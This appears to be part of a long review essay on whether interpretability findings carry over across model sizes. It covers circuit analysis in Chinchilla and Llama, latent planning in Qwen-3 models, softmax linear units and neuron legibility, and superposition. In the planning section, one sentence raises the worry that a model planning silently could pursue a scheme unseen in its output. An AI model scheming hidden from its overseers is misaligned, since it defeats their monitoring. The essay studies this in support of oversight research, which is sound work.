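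The connections between heads can also differ across models. Trott considers induction heads a good candidate for a universal component partly because they always work with a previous-token head. But Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another mechanism in GPT-2, in which an early head attends to the earlier copy of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then attends one position later. This requires a model that adds position information to the residual stream, which GPT-2 does and Anthropic's models at the time did not. Both mechanisms continue "pear seven" with "lamp", but removing previous-token heads would disable only the one that uses them.

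### Seventy billion parameters and above

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether interpretability tools still work on a much larger model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, the DeepMind study that Hendrycks and Hiscott cite as evidence against interpretability. They examined how Chinchilla gets from the text of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question to its letter, A, B, C or D, but not how it determines which answer is correct.

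Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, which makes 5,200 components when the MLP layers are included. Because the components' outputs add up in the residual stream, the researchers could calculate directly how much each one raised the correct letter's score. Just 45 of them, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. Activation patching worked on this model, which is about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. When the researchers copied the activations of these 45 components from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question.

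Some heads in the model gathered information from the text of the correct answer and moved it to the end of the prompt, where "correct letter" heads used it to attend directly to the right label. Experience with small models suggested a different mechanism. By analogy with induction, one might expect the model to attach each letter to the text of its answer, find the right text, and read off the letter.

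What the correct-letter heads compute was harder to establish. The queries and keys of each head are lists of 128 numbers, but for ordinary questions the researchers could compress them to three without any loss in performance. They guessed that these three numbers encoded something like "the Nth item in a list", and tested this by altering the prompts:

- When they changed the punctuation between the answers or removed the introductory sentence, the compressed version worked as well as before.
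- When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, it recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The three numbers therefore seem to encode partly a place in a list and partly the particular letters A to D.
- When they replaced the letters with the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct-letter heads did not seem to contribute.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism is fair in that the explanation failed on fairly mild variations. But part of the explanation generalised, and changes of layout alone made no difference. The techniques for finding the relevant components carried over to a 70-billion-parameter model better than the ability to say what those components represent. This fits the earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who could describe the attention heads they found in plain language partly because names and positions are easy to vary, and who also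 left parts of their circuit unexplained.

Researchers have done little circuit analysis at this size since. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* that most work still stops at around 8 billion parameters. One exception is *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), which studies how models track the beliefs of story characters who may or may not see each other's actions. Most of the smaller models could not do this consistently, so the researchers studied the mechanism in high-performing models such as Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The 70B model got 95% right when characters could see each other's actions and 92% when they could not. Anthropic has also traced circuits in its own Claude models, using a different method.

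*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found a more general mechanism than Chinchilla's letter heads. A few heads encode a condition in their queries, much like the filter function in a programming language. The researchers could extract the condition from one prompt and apply it to another list, in a different format or language. In some situations, though, models instead marked each item as matching or not while reading the list. A researcher who doesn't find filter heads in a second model would therefore have to check whether the prompt had triggered this other strategy.

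### Carrying a circuit from a small model to a large one

If circuits recur, a researcher should be able to use the one in a small model to locate its counterpart in a large one. Shao and colleagues tested this in April 2026. Their method starts with a score for how important each attention head and MLP layer in the small model is to a task. For Llama-3 1B that makes 528 scores. A matrix W converts these into scores for the large model, 700 of them in the case of Llama-3 3B:

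ŝ = s W

A sigmoid function turns each converted score into a number m between 0 and 1, which determines how much of that component's normal activation to keep. The rest comes from a run on a corrupted prompt in which the information needed for the task is wrong:

activation = m · normal + (1 − m) · corrupted

Training adjusts W so that the large model's output stays close to normal while m stays low for most components. The researchers then rank the components by score, keep more and more of them, and average how much of the large model's performance returns. They compare this with the result of scoring the large model's components directly. For a multiple-choice task, and with the best of their training set-ups, they obtained:

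| Small → large model | Untrained W | Transferred circuit | Direct scoring | Transferred ÷ direct | Same, after subtracting the untrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
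| Qwen-2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

Shao and colleagues report the ratio in the second-to-last column, which overstates how well the circuits transfer because an untrained matrix already scores about 0.25. The last column corrects for this, and very little is left for Qwen. The one apparent success, from 1B to 3B, is also weaker than it looks, because direct scoring did poorly on the 3B model (0.47) and was easy to match. On the 8B model, where direct scoring worked well, the transferred circuits recovered at most about a third of the improvement.

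Still, some information about which components matter did transfer between the Llama models. When the researchers shuffled the small model's scores before converting them, the result for 1B to 3B fell from 0.48 to 0.27. On an easier set of science questions, however, shuffled scores still reached 0.40, compared with 0.54 for the best transferred circuit. Matching layers by relative depth alone did no better than an untrained matrix, which agrees with Trott's finding that position is a poor guide. Training W also requires running the large model many times, so the method doesn't remove the need to study that model. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the same matrix then works for many tasks.

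### Abilities that small models lack

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks that small models can do. Tigges and colleagues chose their four tasks for that reason, and they warn that harder tasks, which allow a greater variety of solutions, may show a different pattern. When a model with 160 million parameters already does a task nearly as well as one with 12 billion, training puts little pressure on the larger model to develop another method. The evidence is therefore of little use for judging abilities that appear only in large models, which are the abilities that make frontier models worrying.

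The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the correct letter on multiple-choice questions 26% of the time, about the rate of guessing, compared with 68% for the full-sized model. The smaller model presumably had no working circuit of letter heads to find. But the obstacle may have been the training data rather than size. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that multiple-choice questions were rare in it, and by 2026 Shao and colleagues were using such questions to study circuits in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Similarly, on belief tracking, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored above 80% in both conditions, while the older Llama 2 13B scored 33% and 12%. Some mechanisms that once required a very large model may therefore become available in newer small ones, which is a reason to prefer a recent small model to GPT-2.

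Planning offers a more direct test. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested whether models choose a later word in advance and adapt the earlier words to it, without writing the plan down. This matters for safety because a model that can plan silently could pursue a scheme that nobody sees by reading its output. Hanna and Ameisen count something as planning only if an internal representation of the future word causes the model to produce both that word and a suitable lead-up to it. Predicting the word from the activations isn't enough, since the model may not be using that information.

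In the simplest test, five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters completed the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that has already worked out that the next noun is "accountant" should write "an" rather than "a". The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct. This wasn't because the smaller models failed to work out the later word. On a similar task, they could calculate that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

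Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input using a few active features. The 14-billion-parameter model had planning features for "accountant" that were active before the article. When the researchers switched such features off, the model got worse at choosing "an". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had some of the same features, but far fewer were active when the models made mistakes. Multiplying the activations of those features by five greatly improved the models' answers. The two smallest models seldom had any planning features active.

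How much a smaller model reveals about a larger one thus depends on how much smaller it is. A researcher who studied the 4-billion-parameter model would have found the beginnings of the mechanism and could have guessed what a larger model would do, but one who studied the 1.7-billion-parameter model would have found almost nothing. The same problem arises with the largest models in the range. On rhyming couplets, Qwen-3 models often settled on a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it, whereas earlier work at Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did both. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes models that merely contain clearly detectable information about upcoming text from those that also have an identifiable place where that information affects the output. Whether such a place forms depends on the particular size and architecture. Finding no planning in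 a smaller model is therefore very weak evidence that a larger one doesn't plan.

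## Softmax linear units: one changed function and what it did to neurons

Most components of the circuits described so far are attention heads, which researchers can follow through a larger model without knowing what its neurons represent. Neurons are harder to compare across model sizes because researchers could interpret so few of them, even in small models. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues tried to make neurons easier to interpret by changing the activation function. They trained pairs of transformers with 1 to 64 layers, using the usual GELU in one model of each pair and a softmax linear unit (SoLU) in the other, and then tried to interpret neurons from both. The experiment bears on how much a small design change affects interpretability and whether an improvement seen in small models lasts in large ones, both of which are disputed.

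### From GELU to SoLU

GELU treats each neuron separately, multiplying its input x by roughly sigmoid(1.7x), a number between 0 and 1. Softmax extends the sigmoid from two options to many. It divides a total weight of 1 among all the neurons in the layer, and the largest inputs get most of it. Elhage and colleagues replaced one with the other:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

For a single neuron i, this means:

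SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The sum in the denominator includes every neuron in the layer, so each neuron's output now depends on the others. The team had listed properties that might discourage polysemanticity, and SoLU has several of them. Strongly active neurons suppress the others in the layer, an effect neuroscientists call lateral inhibition. Most outputs are close to zero, and large inputs produce disproportionately large outputs.

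Take a layer of four neurons with inputs (4, 1, 4, 1). Since exp(4) is 54.60 and exp(1) is 2.72, the sum is 114.63. Each 4 gets a weight of 54.60/114.63, or 0.476, and each 1 gets 0.024. The table compares the result with GELU for this vector and two others:

| Input | GELU | Softmax weights | SoLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.00, 0.85, 4.00, 0.85) | (0.476, 0.024, 0.476, 0.024) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
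| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (0.948, 0.017, 0.017, 0.017) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

GELU leaves the small values in the first vector at about a fifth of the large ones, while SoLU reduces them to an eightieth. The other two rows show why SoLU might push features onto single neurons. A feature on one neuron comes through almost intact, but a feature spread evenly over four shrinks to a quarter of its size.

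The last two inputs differ in overall strength, so a fairer comparison is between (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0), which have the same length. GELU turns them into vectors of only slightly different lengths, 1.69 and 1.94, while SoLU turns them into vectors of length 0.50 and 1.42. With SoLU, a feature therefore has more effect on later layers when it has its own neuron, which should push training toward that arrangement.

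Real layers have thousands of neurons, so a neuron needs a much larger input to get the same share of the softmax weight. If 3,071 neurons have an input of 0 and one has an input of 4, that one gets less than 2% of the weight. It would need an input of about 8 to get half. Unless the network learns very large inputs, all of SoLU's outputs are small.

### The extra LayerNorm

On its own, SoLU made neurons look much easier to interpret, but it hurt performance. The models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the larger ones lost more. If networks do well partly because their features overlap, a function that discourages overlap should hurt performance. Elhage and colleagues thought few companies would accept the loss. The largest models already cost millions of dollars to train, and a company would have to spend millions more to get the same performance.

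The team then added a LayerNorm directly after SoLU, hoping to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. This removed the performance penalty. At every size, from about 10 million to 50 billion parameters, the SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times as large (1.01 for the largest). In most cases the loss differed by at most about 0.01, so the typical probability of the correct token differed by at most about 1%. On seven sets of test questions, SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia, with no general trend. Training slowed by less than 1%. The researchers hadn't tuned any settings for SoLU, so the comparison may understate how well it can perform.

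Unfortunately, the LayerNorm may have restored performance by letting the overlapping features back in. Its output doesn't depend on the overall scale of its input, so LN(αv) = LN(v) for any positive number α. However much SoLU shrinks a vector as a whole, the LayerNorm undoes it. Moreover, the denominator of the softmax is a single positive number that all the neurons share, so it cancels too:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)) = LN(x · exp(x))

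One could train the model without the softmax, using x · exp(x), and switch to SoLU afterward. The switch would change only the activations before the LayerNorm, which are the ones researchers examine. The rest of the network would receive exactly the same values.

The exponential in SoLU still favours large inputs over small ones in the same vector, but the penalty on a vector in which no neuron is large disappears. An example with five neurons shows the difference. The first four hold a spread-out feature, which later layers can detect because the first and third neurons have higher values than the second and fourth. The fifth neuron has a feature to itself, which is absent in the first row and strongly present in the second.

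| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0) | (0.28, 0.08, 0.28, 0.08, 0) | (1.18, −0.54, 1.18, −0.54, −1.28) |
| (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 4) | (0.04, 0.01, 0.04, 0.01, 3.45) | (−0.49, −0.51, −0.49, −0.51, 2.00) |

When the fifth neuron is inactive, SoLU reduces the spread-out feature to a faint pattern, but the LayerNorm amplifies it until neighbouring neurons differ by 1.72. When the fifth neuron is active, they differ by only 0.02, which will have little effect on later layers. Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Features with their own neurons dominate whenever they are present, and the others have a large effect only when none of these is active. A researcher who looks at activations before the LayerNorm will see the features with their own neurons clearly and may miss the others entirely.

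One member of the team checked this informally on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples of its activity before and after the LayerNorm by whether they fitted that description. After the LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The result could be biased, because he examined only one neuron and knew whether each example came from before or after the LayerNorm. The team still found the effect striking enough to believe it, and had the same impression from looking at other neurons.

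Others have looked for such hidden features with mixed results. In *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, a hackathon project, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) searched a one-layer SoLU model for neurons that were quiet before the LayerNorm but had a large effect on the output after it. They found no distinct group of them. They also picked out positions where the MLP layer mattered but no neuron stood out, and the LayerNorm amplified these no more than it did random positions. They warn that nobody checked the results carefully. The search for influential quiet neurons was also not well suited to testing the smearing hypothesis, because if a feature is spread over hundreds of neurons, no single one needs to have much effect.

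An informal test on toy networks, *Minor interpretability exploration 2 extending superposition*, fits the original suspicion better. As features became rarer, SoLU led to less superposition than ReLU overall, but much more at low activation levels.

Elhage and colleagues treat the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since it came once the network could overlap its features again. The LayerNorm could also have helped by correcting the scale of the activations, as they first intended, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Barez and colleagues list the displacement of superposition through LayerNorm as SoLU's main limitation. They conclude that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive to compress, and that researchers may have to constrain the whole network.

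### The blinded test

Establishing what a single neuron does can take months. Researchers had earlier devoted two papers to a handful of curve-detecting neurons in a vision model. To cover hundreds of neurons, Elhage and colleagues measured only whether a person could quickly find a plausible interpretation for each one.

"Softmax Linear Units" compared GELU and SoLU models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, using 60 random neurons from each model, 600 in all. For each neuron, one of three members of the team read about 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, on which the neuron was most active. Red shading showed how active it was at each token. The reader had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule, such as "the word 'apple'" or "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The neurons came in random order, and the readers didn't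 know which model they came from.

In the models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of GELU neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons passed. In the 64-layer models, which have around 50 billion parameters, the figures were 33% and 42%.

The team also trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm and the ordinary activation function, and examined 60 of its neurons. The share that passed was about halfway between the shares for the other two models. The LayerNorm alone may therefore provide part of the benefit, although the researchers added it for performance.

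One of the three readers found a much larger effect than the others, passing about 20% of GELU neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons, while the other two passed about 40% and 60%. In a later discussion, the team found that this reader seemed to have been less willing to overlook weak activations. Elhage and colleagues cautiously suggest that a stricter definition of interpretability might make SoLU look even better. But the readers saw activations from before the LayerNorm, where SoLU has already made the weak ones very small. A strict reader will therefore notice fewer weak activations in unrelated text in a SoLU model, even if the LayerNorm later amplifies them. The sparser shading may also have given some readers a hint about which model they were looking at.

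### What 60 neurons can establish

Sixty neurons are a small sample from a model with hundreds of thousands or millions. If a share p of all the neurons in a model would pass the test, the share in a random sample of n varies around p with a standard error of:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.35 and n = 60 this is 6.2 percentage points, and for p = 0.60 it is 6.3. The standard error of the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of the squares, which is 8.8 points. As a rule of thumb, a gap of two standard errors would arise by chance about one time in 20. The reported percentages give the following results, assuming that the four smaller sizes all had rates close to 35% and 60%:

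| Comparison | Gap (points) | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU and SoLU at one size, up to 40 layers (35%, 60%) | 25 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| GELU and SoLU, the four smaller sizes combined | 25 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| GELU and SoLU at 64 layers (33%, 42%) | 8 | 8.8 | 0.9 |
| Benefit at the smaller sizes and benefit at 64 layers (25, 8) | 17 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| SoLU at the smaller sizes and SoLU at 64 layers (60%, 42%) | 18 | 7.1 | 2.6 |
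| LayerNorm alone and either of the other 16-layer models | 12–13 | 9 | 1.4 |

Even a single pair of the smaller models shows the effect fairly clearly, and the results from all four pairs together are very unlikely to be due to chance.

At 64 layers the gap is about one standard error. A 95% confidence interval runs from −9 to +26 points, so SoLU may have had no benefit in the largest model, or the same benefit as in the smaller ones. The evidence that the benefit shrank is weak, though Elhage and colleagues describe a "sharp transition" at this size. If the true benefit were the same at every size, sampling alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 11. There is better evidence that SoLU neurons were less often readable in the largest model than in the smaller ones, but that is a different claim, because it doesn't involve the GELU models.

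These standard errors are also too small, because they account only for which neurons were sampled. The three readers applied different standards, so the shares could shift by several points depending on who rated which neurons. Each kind of model was also trained only once at each size, so a quirk of one run could look like an effect of scale.

Collecting more data would have taken fairly little work once the models existed. Readers would have needed to examine about 270 neurons from each of the two 64-layer models for a gap of 8 points to reach two standard errors. At one to two minutes per neuron, that would have taken 9 to 18 hours in total.

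### Why the largest model might differ

Elhage and colleagues offer two explanations for the 64-layer result and don't choose between them. Neurons in a larger model may represent more sophisticated concepts, so even if a neuron has a single clear meaning, a person is less likely to find it in two minutes. The team had the impression that concepts in the 64-layer model were more sophisticated. Alternatively, something about very deep models, or about how training proceeds in them, may weaken the effect of SoLU.

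The first explanation has some support from a much smaller model. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that describes each neuron by the tokens it responds to and the context it requires. For example, one neuron responds to "except" after words such as "everyone". They ran the program on all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer SoLU model, building each description from 10 text snippets and testing it on 10 others. They scored the descriptions by F1, which is high only if a description catches most of a neuron's activations and raises few false alarms. The average score fell steadily from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. The program matches exact tokens, so it does badly on a neuron that responds to an abstract idea in many wordings, even if the idea is clear. If larger models have more neurons of that kind, a hurried reader will do worse on them too.

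But if the concepts in the largest model were only harder to recognise, the share of readable GELU neurons should have fallen too, and it hardly changed (35% and 33%). The readable neurons in a GELU model may be mostly simple ones, which exist at every size, while SoLU may add more abstract ones that take longer to recognise. Giving readers 20 minutes per neuron instead of two would test this. If the concepts are only harder to recognise, the share of readable SoLU neurons in the 64-layer model should rise to match the share in smaller models.

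The function also differed slightly between model sizes. The team split the larger models across several processors, and each processor computed the softmax and the LayerNorm over its own share of the neurons, so a neuron competed only with those on the same processor. In informal experiments this made no substantial difference to performance or interpretability, though the team gives no figures.

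Whatever the cause, Elhage and colleagues took the result as a warning that ideas that work on small models may work less well on larger ones, and as a reason to test them on frontier models. The warning is sensible, though their figures support it only weakly. The benefit had looked large and consistent at four sizes, including a model of about 12 billion parameters, but the result at the next size up gave them reason to doubt it.

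### What the neurons responded to

The team also explored the SoLU models informally and found that the neurons' roles varied roughly with depth. Tokens are often fragments of words, and many neurons in early layers seem to put them back together. One is active at the "ing" of "Trending", which the tokeniser splits in two. Others separate different uses of the same token. Three neurons respond to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, but not in English. Neurons in middle layers respond to more abstract properties, such as whether a number counts people. In late layers, some neurons do the reverse of the early ones and turn words back into tokens. One is active at "st" and makes "rag" more likely, as in "stragglers".

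The best-supported interpretation is of a neuron in the one-layer model, where the team could check it against the weights. The neuron was active on base64 text, and its weights raised the probability of jumbled mixed-case tokens and lowered that of common English words. This evidence is separate from the snippets, which were all the team had for most neurons in the larger models. They were not very confident in most of those interpretations.

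Some of the neurons suggest how findings might change with size. A small model had a neuron for hexadecimal text, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters, such as "3". Similarly, a small model had one neuron for tokens that look English but are German in context, while a larger one had neurons for individual tokens of this kind, including the German "die". Elhage and colleagues call this neuron splitting. If it is common, a small model's neurons indicate which topics a larger model's neurons will cover, but not how finely they will divide them. A researcher who looked for the small model's hexadecimal neuron in the larger model wouldn't find it, even though the larger model represents hexadecimal in more detail. The evidence is limited to several cases that the team noticed but didn't study closely.

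### Strong and weak activations

After publication, Elhage and colleagues added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. The snippets showed where a neuron was most active, so they could show whether it had one meaning when strongly active, but not whether it had one meaning overall. The team had hoped that the first would indicate the second, but further experiments made this seem less likely, particularly for models designed to give strong activations a single meaning. They concluded that the measure is probably a poor guide for building models whose neurons each have one meaning.

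The test looked only at strong activations, which matters more for SoLU than for an arbitrary change because SoLU pushes strong activations to be clean and makes weak ones harder to see. The rise from 35% to 60% may mean that more neurons have a single meaning. It may also mean that neurons have as many meanings as before, but one now stands out and the rest produce activations too weak to have been examined. The left/right neuron's behavior fits the second explanation.

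The readers also saw no systematic negative examples. A neuron that seems to respond to "apple" may respond only to some uses of the word, and snippets chosen for high activity would not include the uses that leave it inactive. Both problems also affect GELU neurons, but only SoLU creates a particular training pressure to keep a network's other features weak.

Automated measures can also miss weaker activations. Foote and colleagues counted a neuron as active only when it reached half its maximum activation, and tested their descriptions only on snippets that contained some of its strongest activations. Even among these strong activations, SoLU hadn't removed all the mixing of meanings, and some neurons clearly still had several. The program's description of one neuron had three unconnected parts, for a Dutch phrase, an English phrase and a Swedish phrase.

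Anthropic's interpretability team eventually gave up on this approach, as Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The team had thought a model in which every neuron had one meaning would be so useful for research that it would be worth building even if it performed badly. They pushed SoLU's basic idea to its limit by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, so features could not overlap, but the neurons still had several meanings.

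Suppose a layer has one neuron, which is either on or off. Every input has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D. The correct next token is different for each feature.

- If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and has no loss in that case. In the other three quarters of cases it has to guess among three tokens, and its loss is ln 3, or 1.10. The average loss is ¾ × 1.10 = 0.82.
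- If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The average loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

The model does better when its neuron has two meanings. Bricken and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to any neuron in a larger network, over the cases where it is active, and conclude that no change of architecture can give every neuron in a language model a single meaning. The argument depends on the loss function that language models use. With squared error, for example, the model can do equally well whether its neuron has one meaning or two. The team turned next to sparse autoencoders, which avoid this problem because they are trained with squared error, after the language model is finished.

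This rules out complete success, but SoLU's partial success may still be real. A layer with thousands of neurons can give many common features a neuron each, though we can't tell from the calculation how many. The hidden weak activations are a more direct reason to doubt the 60% figure.

### Legibility by design and by accident

Leventov's warning about unfamiliar architectures and the proposal to design models for legibility both require that legibility can change a lot while performance stays the same. This happened in models of up to 40 layers, at least for strong activations.

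Some independent evidence suggests that performance measures can miss such differences. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, 2023) used three- and four-layer SoLU and GELU models that Nanda had trained. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, training only a linear map between the two halves. If two models represent text in similar ways, such a hybrid should work well. Hybrids with SoLU layers first and GELU layers second always did worse than the reverse. Brown and colleagues suggest that SoLU reduces how much information the layers can hold, which tests of overall performance would not reveal.

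In a control experiment, the researchers joined two copies of the same model, and the SoLU copies fitted together better than the GELU copies did. SoLU layers may simply be easier to attach to other layers, which would also explain why hybrids that end in SoLU layers do better. But both mixed hybrids did worse than two joined copies of the GELU model, so the two kinds of model do seem to differ internally. These models have at most 13 million parameters, and the researchers were unsure whether the result would hold in much larger ones.

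OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) also found that the activation function affects legibility, using a different measure. GPT-4 writes an explanation of a neuron, which is scored on how well it predicts the neuron's activity. Training models with different activation functions raised the scores. This makes it less likely that SoLU's effect was peculiar to Anthropic's models or to the people who judged their neurons.

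This evidence covers only activation functions that researchers chose or compared for interpretability, so it doesn't show that a change made for efficiency would have a similar effect. SoLU never became common in deployed models, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes SoLU transformers as uncommon. Researchers therefore mostly have to interpret neurons shaped by functions that nobody chose for interpretability.

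The 16-layer model with only the extra LayerNorm is the closest thing to evidence about accidental changes. The team added that LayerNorm to improve performance, but it seemed to provide about half of SoLU's gain in legibility. If that result is real, an ordinary engineering decision can make a model noticeably easier to interpret, and another could presumably make it harder. This would support Leventov's worry better than SoLU does, but the result is based on 60 neurons and is only 1.4 standard errors from no effect.

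Researchers can already repeat at least part of the comparison. Nanda (2023) proposed running the original test on his own SoLU and GELU models and looking for a better measure in *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, a list of open problems. His models come in pairs with one to four layers, and both models in a pair started with the same weights and saw the same text in the same order. He also suggested checking whether they ended up with similar neurons, and guessed that the neurons would be totally different. If so, a description of one model's neurons would be of no use for the other, even though the two differ only in how they process the same layer.

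## Whether tangled neurons were a fault of older models and tools

Elhage and colleagues designed SoLU to reduce tangling, in which one neuron responds to unrelated things. Researchers first knew this problem from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. One of its neurons responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and the people who first studied the model could explain almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Neurons in language models seemed no easier to explain. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous, argued that the problem came from InceptionV1 and the tools people had used on it. If he is right, the field generalized wrongly from an old model that was harder to interpret than later ones.

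### Why features might share neurons

The standard explanation, which Anthropic researchers published in 2022 in *Toy Models of Superposition*, starts from the limited number of neurons in a network. With one concept per neuron, a network of 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains.

The Anthropic team built a tiny network with a single job, which was to squeeze a list of numbers into a shorter list and then rebuild the original. Each number stands for a feature. It is zero when the feature is absent and somewhere between 0 and 1 when it is present. The network multiplies the list x by a matrix W to get the shorter list h, then uses the same matrix to rebuild x:

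h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the squared differences between x and x′, giving more weight to more important features. When the network had to store five features using only two numbers, the result depended on how often the features occurred. When all five were always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

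A case small enough to work out by hand shows why rarity matters. Suppose two equally important features must share one number. The network can store only the first and always guess the average for the second. Or it can store h = x₁ − x₂, read a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. That works perfectly when only one feature is present. If both are, with values of 0.8 and 0.3, h is 0.5, and the network is off by 0.3 on each. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, the average squared error is p/3 − p²/4 for storing one feature and p²/3 for storing both:

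| Chance that each feature is present | Store one feature | Store both, overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

Overlap is very useful for rare features but does more harm than good for features that are always present. Most of what a language model learns, from Afrikaans to tax law, is absent from most text.

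The toy network's shorter list h has no activation function, which makes it more like the residual stream than an MLP layer. When the team added a ReLU there in a further experiment, the neurons again went from representing one feature each to several as features became rarer. But some researchers think that real networks confine the overlap to the stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that overlap everywhere would create too much noise, and that the stream needs compression far more than the neurons do. The widths of actual models support the second point. GPT-2 small has 48 times as many neurons as its stream has numbers, and K2-Horizon has about 3,000 times as many.

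The features in the main experiments were also unrelated by construction, so any two that overlapped were an arbitrary pair. Features in real data are often related. Persian and Siamese cats, for example, have a great deal in common, and a network with too few neurons might merge them into one feature instead of making one overlap with an unrelated feature, such as trucks. Much of the present dispute is about which of these real networks do.

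### A second look at InceptionV1

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire that he calls informal, Cammarata says that networks merge related things. His working hypothesis is that researchers misread the famous examples of superposition and that the mess in InceptionV1's late layers came from a design that trained badly.

Researchers had interpreted the cat-and-car neuron using feature visualisation, in which an algorithm gradually adjusts an image until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. According to the Chinese technology site Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the older algorithms added whiskers and fur to these images whether or not the neuron detected them, because the model's training images included many cats and dogs. Cammarata's team forced the algorithm to stay close to the activations that real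 images produce. They also looked at what makes a neuron's activation most negative.

On this reading, the neuron detects a V shape. Foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame, the tapering fronts of cars and the spray from a fireboat all activate it. Round things, including round faces and wheels, reduce its activation. This description is better than "cats and cars" because it covers images that contain neither and explains why a wheel, which is part of a car, has the opposite effect.

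The other famous example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread across a group of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera squarely and symmetrically, as both dogs and cars often do in photographs. The two researchers published no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata has neither seen another nor heard of one from anyone else. One circuit is weak evidence for a belief about neural networks in general, but the belief never rested on this one alone. Later evidence came from the toy models and the SoLU result, in which performance recovered once the network could overlap its features again.

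Cammarata tested the late layers by giving InceptionV1 the kind of architectural improvements that developers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, while keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original, but 99–100% were in the improved version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had more general neurons, such as a single one for cars where a larger version had several for particular kinds of car. This resembles the neuron splitting that Elhage and colleagues noticed in SoLU models.

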